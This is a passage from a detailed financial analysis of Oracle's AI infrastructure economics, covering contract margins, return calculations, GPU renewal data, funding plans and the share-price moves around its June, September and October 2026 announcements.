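The gross margin is 36% in a normal year but 35% over the whole contract, because $570 million of the costs come before there is any revenue.

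Large customers can usually negotiate lower prices, but Fortune (2025) reported that Magouyrk said the example was "illustrative of even the very largest customers". AI still earns less profit per dollar of revenue than any other part of Oracle's cloud infrastructure. In the same presentation, Magouyrk put gross margins at 65% to 80% for established businesses that run databases and other software on Oracle's cloud, and at 40% to 60% for younger companies that built their products on the cloud.

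Oracle later reported a 32% gross margin on the AI capacity it delivered in the quarter to February 2026, and compared this with guidance of 30%. That is near the low end of the promised range. The margin is presumably an estimate for the life of the contracts, since the capacity had only just started to earn money.

### What a return in the high 20s means

On the June call, Zelnick asked how investors should judge Oracle's returns during such heavy spending. Maxson answered with what she called a back-of-the-envelope formula, which she applies to a single project after its revenue has fully ramped up:

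ROIC = (after-tax operating profit + depreciation) ÷ gross investment

The example project fits her answer. Its yearly profit of $3.6 billion is about $2.9 billion after tax at 20%. Adding $4.2 billion of depreciation gives $7.1 billion, which is 28% of the $25 billion spent on equipment. This calculation excludes the cost of Oracle's research, sales and administration. It also excludes the buildings from the investment, because Oracle rents them and the rent is already subtracted from the profit.

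The usual definition of ROIC doesn't add depreciation back, so by that measure the project earns $2.9 billion on $25 billion, or about 12%. It counts depreciation as a cost because equipment wears out or goes out of date, and the money needed to replace it is not a gain. A bank that lends $100 at 28% receives $28 a year and later gets its $100 back, whereas Oracle receives the $28 but is left with old servers instead of the $100.

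Maxson's figure is still useful for measuring how quickly a project pays back its cost, but investors can't compare it with an interest rate or another company's ordinary ROIC. To make those comparisons, they need the internal rate of return, which is the interest rate a bank would have to charge on a $100 loan to receive the same payments. The next table assumes $27 a year after tax and equipment that is worthless at the end. Oracle's ROIC is 27% in every row.

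| Equipment lasts | Total received | Gain after recovering $100 | Usual ROIC, on original cost | Internal rate of return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 years | $108 | $8 | 2% | 3% |
| 5 years | $135 | $35 | 7% | 11% |
| 6 years | $162 | $62 | 10% | 16% |
| 7 years | $189 | $89 | 13% | 19% |

Recovering the $100 takes about three years and eight months, so nearly all the gain comes from the fifth year onward. If the equipment lasts only four years, the return is lower than the interest rate on Oracle's debt.

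A six-year contract, as in Oracle's example, secures most of this return if the customer can pay. On the same terms, a five-year contract like OpenAI's would secure a return of about 11%, and any further return would depend on renting out the used equipment. Maxson said her estimate didn't count on GPUs lasting longer than planned, which would be an extra benefit.

### How long do GPUs keep earning?

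A GPU can stop earning money because it breaks, or because customers will no longer pay enough to cover its power and space. It may well become unprofitable before it breaks. New chips do more computing with the same electricity, so where power is scarce, an owner may earn more by replacing old chips that still work.

Oracle has published two sets of figures on what happens when customers' contracts end.

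| | Quarter to May 2026 | Quarter to August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all GPUs in use | 97.5% | 97.9% |
| GPUs up for renewal | 35,000, from 59 customers | Not given |
| Outcome | 49% of the customers renewed, for 92% of the GPUs | Renewed or resold at prices 20% higher |
| Age of those GPUs | Not given | Most were four years or older |

The figure of 35,000 comes from Oracle's published text of Magouyrk's June remarks and is more reliable than the 30,500 in Moomoo's machine-generated transcript. According to Oracle's text, four customers each signed contracts for more than $8 billion that quarter.

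The 49% renewal rate makes the loss look larger than it was, because the customers who left were small. About 30 customers gave up 2,800 GPUs, an average of fewer than 100 each, while those who stayed kept an average of about 1,100. Oracle resold most of the returned GPUs within the quarter.

The September figures are better evidence of how long the hardware stays useful. GPUs that were four years old by August 2026 went into service before ChatGPT came out, and several generations of better chips have followed. If customers will pay 20% more for the older GPUs, then the most pessimistic case, that they are worthless after four years, is wrong.

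But the 20% increase is less impressive than it looks. Some of the old contracts probably date from before the AI boom, when GPUs were easier to get. The figure covers all the GPUs up for renewal, so the increase may have been smaller for the oldest ones. It also leaves out GPUs that had already broken or that Oracle had retired. In a shortage, customers who can't get new chips will rent old ones, so almost any working GPU will be in use.

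The equipment Oracle is buying in fiscal 2027 will be four years old in about 2031. By then, Oracle and its rivals will have added far more capacity than was up for renewal in 2026. The 35,000 GPUs in the June figures are about an eighth of the number Oracle delivered the following quarter. If a very large customer left, all its GPUs would come onto the market at once.

Moerdler asked in June how competitors' new data centers would affect Oracle's renewals and margins. Magouyrk replied that demand was still "massively higher than supply" and that renewals depended largely on how well Oracle served its customers. Good service may keep a customer, but it won't protect Oracle's prices if competitors have plenty of spare GPUs and charge much less.

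In the example project, later prices matter a lot if the first customer signs for only four years, because Oracle would then have to rent the same equipment to someone else for the last two.

| Price in years five and six | Internal rate of return |
| --- | --- |
| 20% higher | 19% |
| Unchanged | 17% |
| 50% lower | Between 11% and 12% |
| No customer | 7%, before rent on the empty building |

Another 20% premium like September's would raise the return by two percentage points. Halving the price would lower it by almost six points, because rent and power would still cost the same.

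Hardware life also affects Oracle's reported profit. Depreciation was $7.6 billion in fiscal 2026, but combined capex for fiscal 2026 and 2027 should be about $148 billion. If Oracle depreciates all of it over six years, as in its example, the yearly charge will be about $25 billion. With a four-year life, the yearly charge would be $37 billion. The $12 billion difference is more than 40% of Oracle's non-GAAP operating profit in fiscal 2026.

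### Why gross margin falls while sites fill up

Oracle's gross margin has fallen quickly as its infrastructure business has grown. Maxson attributed the decline to the cost of opening data centers before they are full and to the growing share of revenue from a less profitable business.

To see the effect of opening costs, suppose all the buildings in the example project are open but only half the equipment is installed and earning revenue. Annual revenue is $5 billion and equipment costs are $2.1 billion, both half the full amount, but Oracle still pays the full $2.2 billion for land, buildings and power. Gross profit is $0.7 billion, a margin of 14%, compared with 36% when the site is full. The actual margin would be a little higher because a half-empty site uses less power.

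The news site The Information had coincidentally reported the same 14% margin for Oracle's AI cloud business shortly before the October 2025 meeting. According to TipRanks, Oracle replied that the figure reflected the cost of setting up data centers before customers could use them, and that the margin over a whole contract was 35%. The half-full site shows that this explanation is possible, but Oracle did not publish the accounts of any actual site that could confirm it.

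Analysts had also expected less than Oracle promised. A week before the meeting, Siti Panigrahi of Mizuho had estimated a gross margin of 25%, according to MarketWatch's *Oracle's stock rises as Wall Street's AI profitability concerns are put to rest*. But the investment firm Bernstein called concerns about the profitability of Oracle's AI business "overblown", according to CRN. TipRanks noted that CoreWeave, which also rents out GPUs, had recently reported a gross margin of 51%. That comparison is weak because companies differ in which depreciation they include in the direct costs that determine gross margin.

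Oracle's results since then allow a rough test, which assumes that cloud infrastructure always earns a 35% gross margin and that the gross margin on everything else stays at its level of a year earlier.

| | Infrastructure's share of revenue | Gross margin on these assumptions | Actual gross margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quarter to May 2026 | 30%, up from 19% | 65% | About 65% |
| Quarter to August 2026 | 38%, up from 22% | 60% to 61% | About 60% |

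Oracle's changing business mix can therefore explain almost all of the fall in its gross margin. This is mildly good news, because it means the average margin on infrastructure didn't collapse while Oracle was opening sites at record speed.

But the AI part probably earned less than 35%, because infrastructure revenue also includes cloud databases, which earn much more. In October 2025 Oracle expected databases and related products to bring in $4.3 billion in fiscal 2027, or about $1.1 billion a quarter. If they earned about 72%, the middle of the range Magouyrk gave for established businesses, the rest of infrastructure earned somewhat less than 30% in the quarter to August. Sites that were still filling up could easily explain this.

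Maxson expected infrastructure margins to improve rapidly as projects reached their full contracted revenue. In September, she told DiFucci that Oracle's overall gross margin should flatten over the next couple of years, once the ramp-up finished (*Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript*). By then, the margin should show whether sites at full contracted revenue earn 35%.

### Who pays when components cost more?

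Magouyrk said in June that unless Oracle already knows its costs for a contract, it lets the price change with them. Those costs include space, power, staff and components. In September, with component prices still rising, he said he expected no effect on gross margins and that the earlier guidance still held.

The effect on returns depends on how much of the increase the customer pays. Morningstar estimated that the capex planned for fiscal 2027 would provide nearly three gigawatts of capacity, which would produce over $30 billion of revenue a year. Revenue per gigawatt would be about the same as in Oracle's example, but capex would be about $31 billion per gigawatt instead of $25 billion.

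The table applies the higher equipment cost to the example project, again with a six-year life and 20% tax.

| Equipment cost | What the customer pays | Yearly revenue | Gross margin, normal year | Oracle's ROIC | Internal rate of return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $25 billion | Original price | $10.0 billion | 36% | 28% | 17% |
| $31 billion | Original price | $10.0 billion | 26% | 23% | 11% |
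| $31 billion | Original price plus the extra cost | $11.0 billion | 33% | 26% | 14% |
| $31 billion | Enough to keep the same margin | $11.6 billion | 36% | 27% | 16% |

If Oracle can't raise its price, the margin falls below the promised range and the return drops by about a third. If it can pass on only the extra $1 billion a year, its yearly profit in dollars stays the same, but it has invested $6 billion more to earn it. It's unclear from Magouyrk's remarks whether Oracle's contracts protect the profit in dollars or the margin as a percentage.

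Morningstar's estimate doesn't prove that Oracle's returns have fallen this far. Some of the capex pays for ordinary cloud equipment or for sites that will open after fiscal 2027, so the equipment for one gigawatt of AI capacity may cost less than $31 billion. CRN cites an October 2025 William Blair estimate of about $25 billion per gigawatt, the same as in Oracle's example, but much of the rise in memory prices came after that estimate.

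Floating prices protect Oracle if new equipment gets more expensive during a contract, but not if computing is cheap when the contract ends. Equipment that Oracle bought when prices were highest would then compete with newer chips that may cost less and do more.

### Margins when the customer pays for the GPUs

Oracle promises that its margins on prepaid and customer-supplied contracts are at least as good as on its other contracts. This promise is worth more for the prepaid contracts than for the customer-supplied ones.

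In the earlier example of the $100 server, Oracle makes a profit of $6 on annual revenue of $30, a margin of 20%. A prepaid contract produces the same revenue and profit, so an equal margin means an equal profit. When the customer supplies the server, Oracle's revenue is only $10, so if it still makes $6, its margin is 60%. It could cut its price to $5 and still report a margin of 20%, but its profit would be only $1.

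Margins on customer-supplied hardware should therefore be much higher than on ordinary contracts. Otherwise Oracle earns less from the same power and floor space. Earning less may still be reasonable, because the customer takes the risk that the GPUs quickly lose their value, and Oracle can use its own money elsewhere.

Maxson said ROIC on customer-supplied hardware would be even higher than the high 20s. This is almost certainly true, because Oracle invests so little. On a contract that needs only $10 of Oracle's equipment, even a small profit can be a very high percentage return. To compare such contracts with ordinary ones, investors would need to know the profit per megawatt, because Oracle is short of power and buildings.

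### From project margins to the target for fiscal 2030

At its October 2026 investor day, Oracle forecast a non-GAAP operating margin of at least 40% for fiscal 2030, compared with 43% in fiscal 2026. A 40% margin on revenue of $225 billion would be an operating profit of $90 billion, about three times the $29 billion Oracle earned in fiscal 2026.

Oracle could reach an operating margin of 40% even though its main business has a gross margin of 35%, because its other businesses have far higher margins and infrastructure needs little extra spending on research and sales. Maxson gave the second reason in September, when she called operating margin the key measure of value.

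The table tests the target using the infrastructure and database revenue that Oracle forecast in October 2025 and an assumed 75% margin on its other businesses, roughly what they earn now.

| Fiscal 2030 | Revenue | Assumed gross margin | Gross profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infrastructure other than databases | $146 billion | 35% | $51.1 billion |
| Cloud databases and related products | $20 billion | 72% | $14.4 billion |
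| Applications, software, hardware and services | $59 billion | 75% | $44.3 billion |
| Total | $225 billion | 49% | $109.8 billion |

To make an operating profit of $90 billion, Oracle could spend just under $20 billion on overheads. It spent $20.2 billion in fiscal 2026, including stock compensation that the non-GAAP figure leaves out. So the target is consistent with a 35% margin on AI infrastructure only if overheads hardly grow while revenue more than triples. Oracle has kept overheads almost flat for a year, partly by cutting staff, and would have to do something similar for another four years.

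If the margin on infrastructure other than databases were 30%, the low end of Oracle's range for AI, gross profit would be $7.3 billion lower and Oracle could spend only about $12.5 billion on overheads. William Blair was less optimistic in October 2025. It expected the operating margin to fall to 33% in fiscal 2028, stay there in fiscal 2029 and perhaps start to recover in fiscal 2030. A 33% margin on $225 billion of revenue would still produce an operating profit of $74 billion, two and a half times as much as in fiscal 2026, but Oracle would have invested several times as much capital to earn it.

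## Why did the shares fall after results that beat forecasts?

Oracle's shares closed 8.5% lower on June 11, 2026, most likely because the company had announced far more spending and fundraising than investors expected, without promising more revenue for fiscal 2027. A warning about gross margin probably added to the fall, while weakness in other technology shares explains little of it. The shares lost much more in late June and July. They rose 10.7% on October 28, when Oracle limited its future fundraising and said when its free cash flow would turn positive.

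### The share price from June to October

Oracle's shares closed at about $201 before the results. Press reports put the June fall at between 7% and almost 13%, because the price moved a lot between the evening of June 10 and the close the next day.

| Time | Change from the June 10 close | Price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 10, evening | −10.7% | $179.82 |
| June 11, before the market opened | −7.2% | $186.70 |
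| June 11, morning | −12.6% | About $176 |
| June 11, close | −8.5% | About $184 |

TradingPedia (2026) gives the evening price, Reuters the early-morning price, and StockStory's *Why Oracle (ORCL) Stock Is Down Today* (2026) the 12.6% fall. The closing figure, from trade.var.gg's *ORCL FY2026-Q4 earnings* (2026), is the right one for comparisons with other days. By the close, the fall had taken about $49 billion off Oracle's market value of $579 billion.

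During trading, Ajmera and Singh wrote in *Oracle shares slide as hefty AI spending, debt plans spook investors* that Oracle was heading for its biggest one-day drop since January 2025. The shares recovered enough by the close that the drop was smaller than one in December 2025 and another on June 5, just before the results, when they lost 9.6% and closed at $213.68. The Miami Herald's *Oracle suffers its roughest session in months ahead of earnings* attributed the June 5 fall to the chip designer Broadcom and a strong jobs report rather than to Oracle.

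| Date in 2026 | Price | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 10 | About $201 | Close before the results |
| June 11 | About $184 | Close after the results |
| June 18 | $182 | Little change over the following week |
| June 26 | $149 | Report of a possible delay to OpenAI's share listing |
| July | About $115 | Lowest point of the year |
| September 10 | About $153 | Close before the next results |
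| October 27 | About $130 | Close before the investor day |
| October 28 | About $144 | Close after the investor day |

Oracle's shares later fell 18.4% in five sessions, apparently those ending on June 26, according to CNBC, as cited in Herald Business' *CAPEX surges 162% on data center investment*. It was their steepest weekly decline since August 2001, and the loss of $33 was about twice that of June 11. The New York Times had reported that OpenAI might postpone its initial public offering until 2027. OpenAI needs investors' money to cover its losses, so a delay made its future payments to Oracle look less certain.

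By July Oracle's shares had fallen about 65% from their September 2025 peak. Webull called it the company's worst drop from a peak since the dot-com bust of 2000 to 2002, when the shares lost about 84%.

### Why a share can fall on good news

A share price already reflects the results investors expect. If everyone expects a company to earn $1.96 a share and it does, investors have learned nothing that would move the price. The next table therefore compares Oracle's figures with the forecasts. The earnings, revenue and backlog forecasts come from SiliconANGLE and CNBC's *Oracle shares tumble 11% on increased capital raise, cash concerns*.

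| | Consensus | Oracle's figure | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earnings per share, quarter to May, without one-time gains | $1.96 | $2.03 | +$0.07 |
| Earnings per share, fiscal 2027 | $8.01 | $8.05 | +$0.04 |
| Revenue, fiscal 2027 | $88.9 billion | $90 billion | +$1.1 billion |
| RPO, end of May | $596 billion | $638 billion | +$42 billion |
| Reported capex, fiscal 2027 | $68–72 billion | $90–95 billion | +$18–27 billion |

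The better-than-expected earnings were worth a few cents a share, against a share price of $201. The backlog surprise was much larger in dollars, but most of a contract's revenue goes toward delivering it. In Oracle's example of a $60 billion contract, the equipment costs $25 billion and the after-tax receipts are worth $31 billion today at a 10% discount rate. The contract therefore adds about $6 billion of value, a tenth of its revenue. On the same terms, an extra $42 billion of backlog would add about $4 billion, or less than $1.50 a share. Prepaid contracts may be worth more, since Oracle puts in less of its own money.

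Discounting also shows how extra spending affects a share price. A 10% discount rate means investors value $110 next year the same as $100 today. Suppose they expect a firm to spend $100 today and receive $27 a year for six years, starting in a year. The receipts are worth $117.60 today, so the plan adds $17.60 to the firm's value. The firm then announces that it will spend $130 instead.

| What the extra $30 does | Change in the firm's value |
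| --- | --- |
| Brings in nothing more | −$30.00 |
| Replaces $30 that investors expected it to spend next year | −$2.70 |
| Earns the same return as the first $100, but a year later | +$2.10 |
| Earns that same return, but investors now want 13% a year because the firm looks riskier | −$11.00 |

Investors can't tell from one year's unchanged revenue guidance which row applies, because the largest new sites open later. To the extent that the extra spending pays for those sites, the first row is too pessimistic. But the cost was immediate, and investors had to trust that the revenue would come later.

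The first row can't account for the whole fall either. If Oracle wasted all $18 billion to $27 billion of the unexpected spending, it would lose $6 to $9 a share, but the shares fell $17. The loss would be even smaller because customers were going to prepay for some of the equipment. So investors must have changed their minds about something beyond fiscal 2027's spending, such as how much Oracle would spend in later years, what it would earn, or how risky it was.

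Oracle's valuation since the fall also fits investor doubts about its later years and its finances far better than doubts about its next few quarters. Just before the fall, Oracle's shares traded at 24.6 times the earnings that analysts expected over the next 12 months, and Microsoft's at 20.5 times, according to Ajmera and Singh. In September, the multiples were 16.9 for Oracle and 23.8 for Microsoft, according to Reuters' *Oracle shares rise as AI cloud backlog beats estimates* (2026). Oracle's expected earnings had risen from about $8.20 a share to at least $9 (each price divided by its multiple), partly because the 12 months covered had moved forward. Investors were therefore paying much less for each dollar of Oracle's expected earnings, and more for each dollar of Microsoft's.

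### Was it the whole sector?

Technology shares were already weak. UBS Global Wealth Management had downgraded European IT shares, and on June 11 the German software company SAP fell 4.4% and the French IT-services company Capgemini fell 3.6%. Oracle had lost 3.1% on June 9, a drop StockStory linked to Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Investors feared that such models could do work that companies now buy software to do.

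But the 8.5% fall does not include the losses before June 10, and its timing suggests that Oracle's own news caused it. The shares were already down 9% at 7:43 p.m. on June 10, within hours of the report and long before European trading opened. Reuters described Oracle's slide as one of the things weighing on SAP and Capgemini. Even if general weakness had caused all of SAP's fall and hit Oracle equally, it would explain only half of Oracle's fall.

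### Which part of Oracle's news did the damage?

Briefing.com's *Oracle falls as AI Backlog Soars, But Investors Wanted Better Guidance, Margins* (2026) said the biggest disappointment was probably that Oracle left its revenue guidance unchanged at $90 billion. It argued that, with so many data centers under construction, investors wanted a sign that demand was exceeding Oracle's targets.

The published forecasts don't support the idea that Oracle's revenue guidance disappointed investors, since the consensus was $1.1 billion below it. Shareholders may still have hoped for more than analysts forecast. The shares had gained 24% between March 11 and June 10, although Oracle had not raised its revenue forecast in that time. Some disappointment is likely, but in September Oracle again forecast revenue of at least $90 billion and the shares rose. The unchanged guidance probably hurt the shares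 in June mainly because it came with much higher planned capital spending.

The gross-margin warning was more clearly a surprise. StockStory reports that Stifel, an investment bank, thought cloud infrastructure growth met expectations but concluded from Oracle's remarks that margins would fall further than analysts had modelled. Citizens JMP also mentioned pressure on margins, capital spending, funding and returns. But Oracle raised its fiscal 2027 earnings guidance the same day. The warning would matter more to an investor who doubted that margins would recover once the sites were full.

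CNBC's first explanation for the fall was the capital raise, particularly the $20 billion that Oracle had not announced before. Selling new shares at a fair price does not by itself make existing shares worth less. A company worth $579 billion that sells $20 billion of new shares has $20 billion more in cash, so it is worth $599 billion. The price can still fall if investors learn from the news that the company will run short of cash sooner than they thought, or if they expect it to invest the money badly.

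The effects of the capex plan and the funding plan on the share price are almost impossible to separate, because the funding is for the capex. The order of the announcements doesn't help much. Oracle's release contained the funding plan and the revenue guidance. The capex forecast and, according to MetaTrader's *Oracle Shares Tank Despite Q4 Earnings Beat*, the margin warning came later, on the call. A share price from between the release and the call might have shown which mattered more, but the 9% fall at 7:43 p.m. came after both.

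The analysts' notes may explain why the loss in market value was larger than one year's extra spending. Melius Research doubted whether Oracle could stick to its capex plan if OpenAI or Anthropic offered it more business, and noted that competitors could take its customers if it held back. If Melius was right, spending could exceed $95 billion, and investors had to allow for further increases in fiscal 2028 and beyond. Evercore expected the pace of financing, the debt and the share sales to remain a key debate for investors even if demand stayed strong.

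### The case for buying the shares

Many analysts saw the same figures and recommended buying the shares. J.P. Morgan thought steady demand would support the shares, provided Oracle's cloud business kept growing faster than those of its largest rivals. Piper Sandler expected the company to "remain debated" but was positive about the growth AI would bring. Bank of America also recommended buying, though it estimated that OpenAI accounted for more than half of the backlog.

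The case for Oracle's extra spending is stronger than the share price alone suggests. Its backlog had beaten the forecast, nearly all its GPUs were in use, and customers were paying for most of the equipment in the new contracts. If Oracle earns the return it has promised on that spending, the firm will be worth slightly more, as in the third row of the example. An investor who waits for the revenue before buying will probably have to pay a higher price.

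Rebecca Wettemann of the research firm Valoir accepted part of this argument. She expected cloud infrastructure margins to improve as new data centers came online, but said Oracle had "too many eggs in the OpenAI basket". The high projected return depends on the main customer being able to pay, and the optimists had no special information about whether it could. J.P. Morgan itself listed bookings and data center openings among the risks.

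After the worst week in June, 71% of analysts still rated the shares a buy, according to FactSet figures in Herald Business. Brokers' analysts recommend buying far more often than selling, so this is a weaker endorsement than it sounds. Anyone who bought on June 10 had lost money by October, but that doesn't refute the case for buying, which rests on cash that Oracle expects to produce from fiscal 2028 onward.

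### How the shares reacted to other reports

Four other reports since September 2025 help show which kinds of news move Oracle's shares. The table gives the change in share price by the next day's close, or before the market opened for September 2026.

| Report | Share price | Change in RPO over the quarter | Capex guidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | +36% | +$317 billion | Raised by $10 billion |
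| December 2025 | −11% | +$68 billion | Raised by $15 billion |
| March 2026 | +9% | +$29 billion | Unchanged |
| June 2026 | −8.5% | +$85 billion | $18–27 billion above consensus |
| September 2026 | +5.5% | +$26 billion | Unchanged |

In the last four reports, the shares fell when Oracle announced much higher capex and rose when it left its plan unchanged. The shares also fell in the two quarters when the backlog grew most. Investors seem to have stopped treating new contracts as good news if Oracle had to pay for the equipment. This is a very small sample, though, and each report contained a lot of other news.

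The December report is the closest match to June's. Fortune reported that the shares fell to $198.85 after Oracle raised its forecast for the year and revealed quarterly capex of about $12 billion, compared with the $8.25 billion analysts had expected. Oracle did not publish its plan to raise up to $50 billion until almost two months later, so a jump in capex was enough to bring the shares down without a detailed funding plan, although investors could easily guess that Oracle would have to borrow.

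Oracle's negative free cash flow for fiscal 2026 is unlikely to have been what shocked investors in June, although many headlines mentioned it. In March, the company's cash burn over the previous four quarters was slightly larger than the one it reported in June, but it kept its capex guidance, forecast $90 billion of revenue for fiscal 2027 and said its new AI contracts would mostly not require it to raise more money. The shares rose from $148.88 to $162.55, according to trade.var.gg's *ORCL · FY2026-Q3 · Mar 10, 2026 release* (2026).

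September 2026 is another useful comparison with June because revenue guidance was unchanged and gross margin was falling both times. In September, however, capex guidance was also unchanged, and Oracle needed no extra capital for its new contracts. Free cash flow was minus $5.4 billion, against a forecast of minus $9.6 billion, according to KSL's *Oracle tops estimates as AI demand tempers cash-burn fears*. Customers' prepayments covered $11.4 billion of the quarter's capex, so without them free cash flow would have been far worse than forecast. J.P. Morgan thought the results should ease worries about the backlog, its conversion into revenue and further capital raises.

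September 2025 was an exception. Oracle raised its capex forecast and missed estimates of both revenue and earnings (Observatorio Global UDLAP, *Oracle pops 27% on cloud growth projections even as earnings miss estimates*), yet the shares had their best day since 1992. Winvesta's *Oracle stock surges 36% on AI cloud growth projections* puts the gain in market value at $244 billion. The backlog had more than tripled, which was a far bigger surprise than anything in the later reports.

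That gain also helps to explain the falls that followed. If new contracts are worth a tenth of their revenue, as in Oracle's example project, the $317 billion signed that quarter was worth about $32 billion. Investors were also paying for many contracts that Oracle had not yet signed, or for much higher returns than it later promised. The June price was already 39% below the September peak, but it probably still reflected some of those expectations.

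### October 28

The shares' reaction to the October investor day is the best evidence that funding was a large part of the problem in June. Oracle left its fiscal 2030 revenue and earnings-per-share targets unchanged from a year earlier, although some institutions had thought it might raise them, according to 财联社. The main financial news was the limit on fundraising and the dates for peak capital spending and positive free cash flow.

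Prior (2026) reports in *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Adds $40 Billion In Market Value After Investor Day Targets* that the shares had been flat at about $130 until 2:20 p.m., then jumped 13% within minutes of the announcement. They closed 10.7% higher, which added more than $40 billion to Oracle's market value. The analyst Anurag Rana said the plan should ease fears that capital spending would stay high beyond the next two years, which was close to the worry Melius had raised in June.

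In June, Oracle gave investors neither a limit on fundraising nor a date for positive cash flow. If providing both could add $40 billion to its market value without any increase in the long-term targets, then investors had probably been taking a similar amount off that value because they had neither.

The October rise can't prove what caused the June fall, because the circumstances had changed. S&P had cut Oracle's credit rating in July, and Prior reports that the cost of insuring its debt against default had been rising, so investors may have worried much more about funding in October than in June. Oracle also made several announcements on the same day as the fundraising limit. Dina reports that it said it would rent out Google's AI chips in its cloud, and it also set a free-cash-flow target for fiscal 2029 that was far above analysts' forecasts. An investor could have bought the shares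 because of that target and cared little about the limit.

Other AI companies' shares rose on October 28 too. CoreWeave gained about 7%, and Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment for data centers, gained about 16%, more than Oracle. Oracle's announcement may have lifted them, but Vertiv's larger gain suggests that other news was also helping the sector. Nvidia and Meta slipped about 1%, so this was not a general rally in technology shares.

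The shares were trading at about $144, still 28% below their price before the June results and about 25% below their price at the start of the year.
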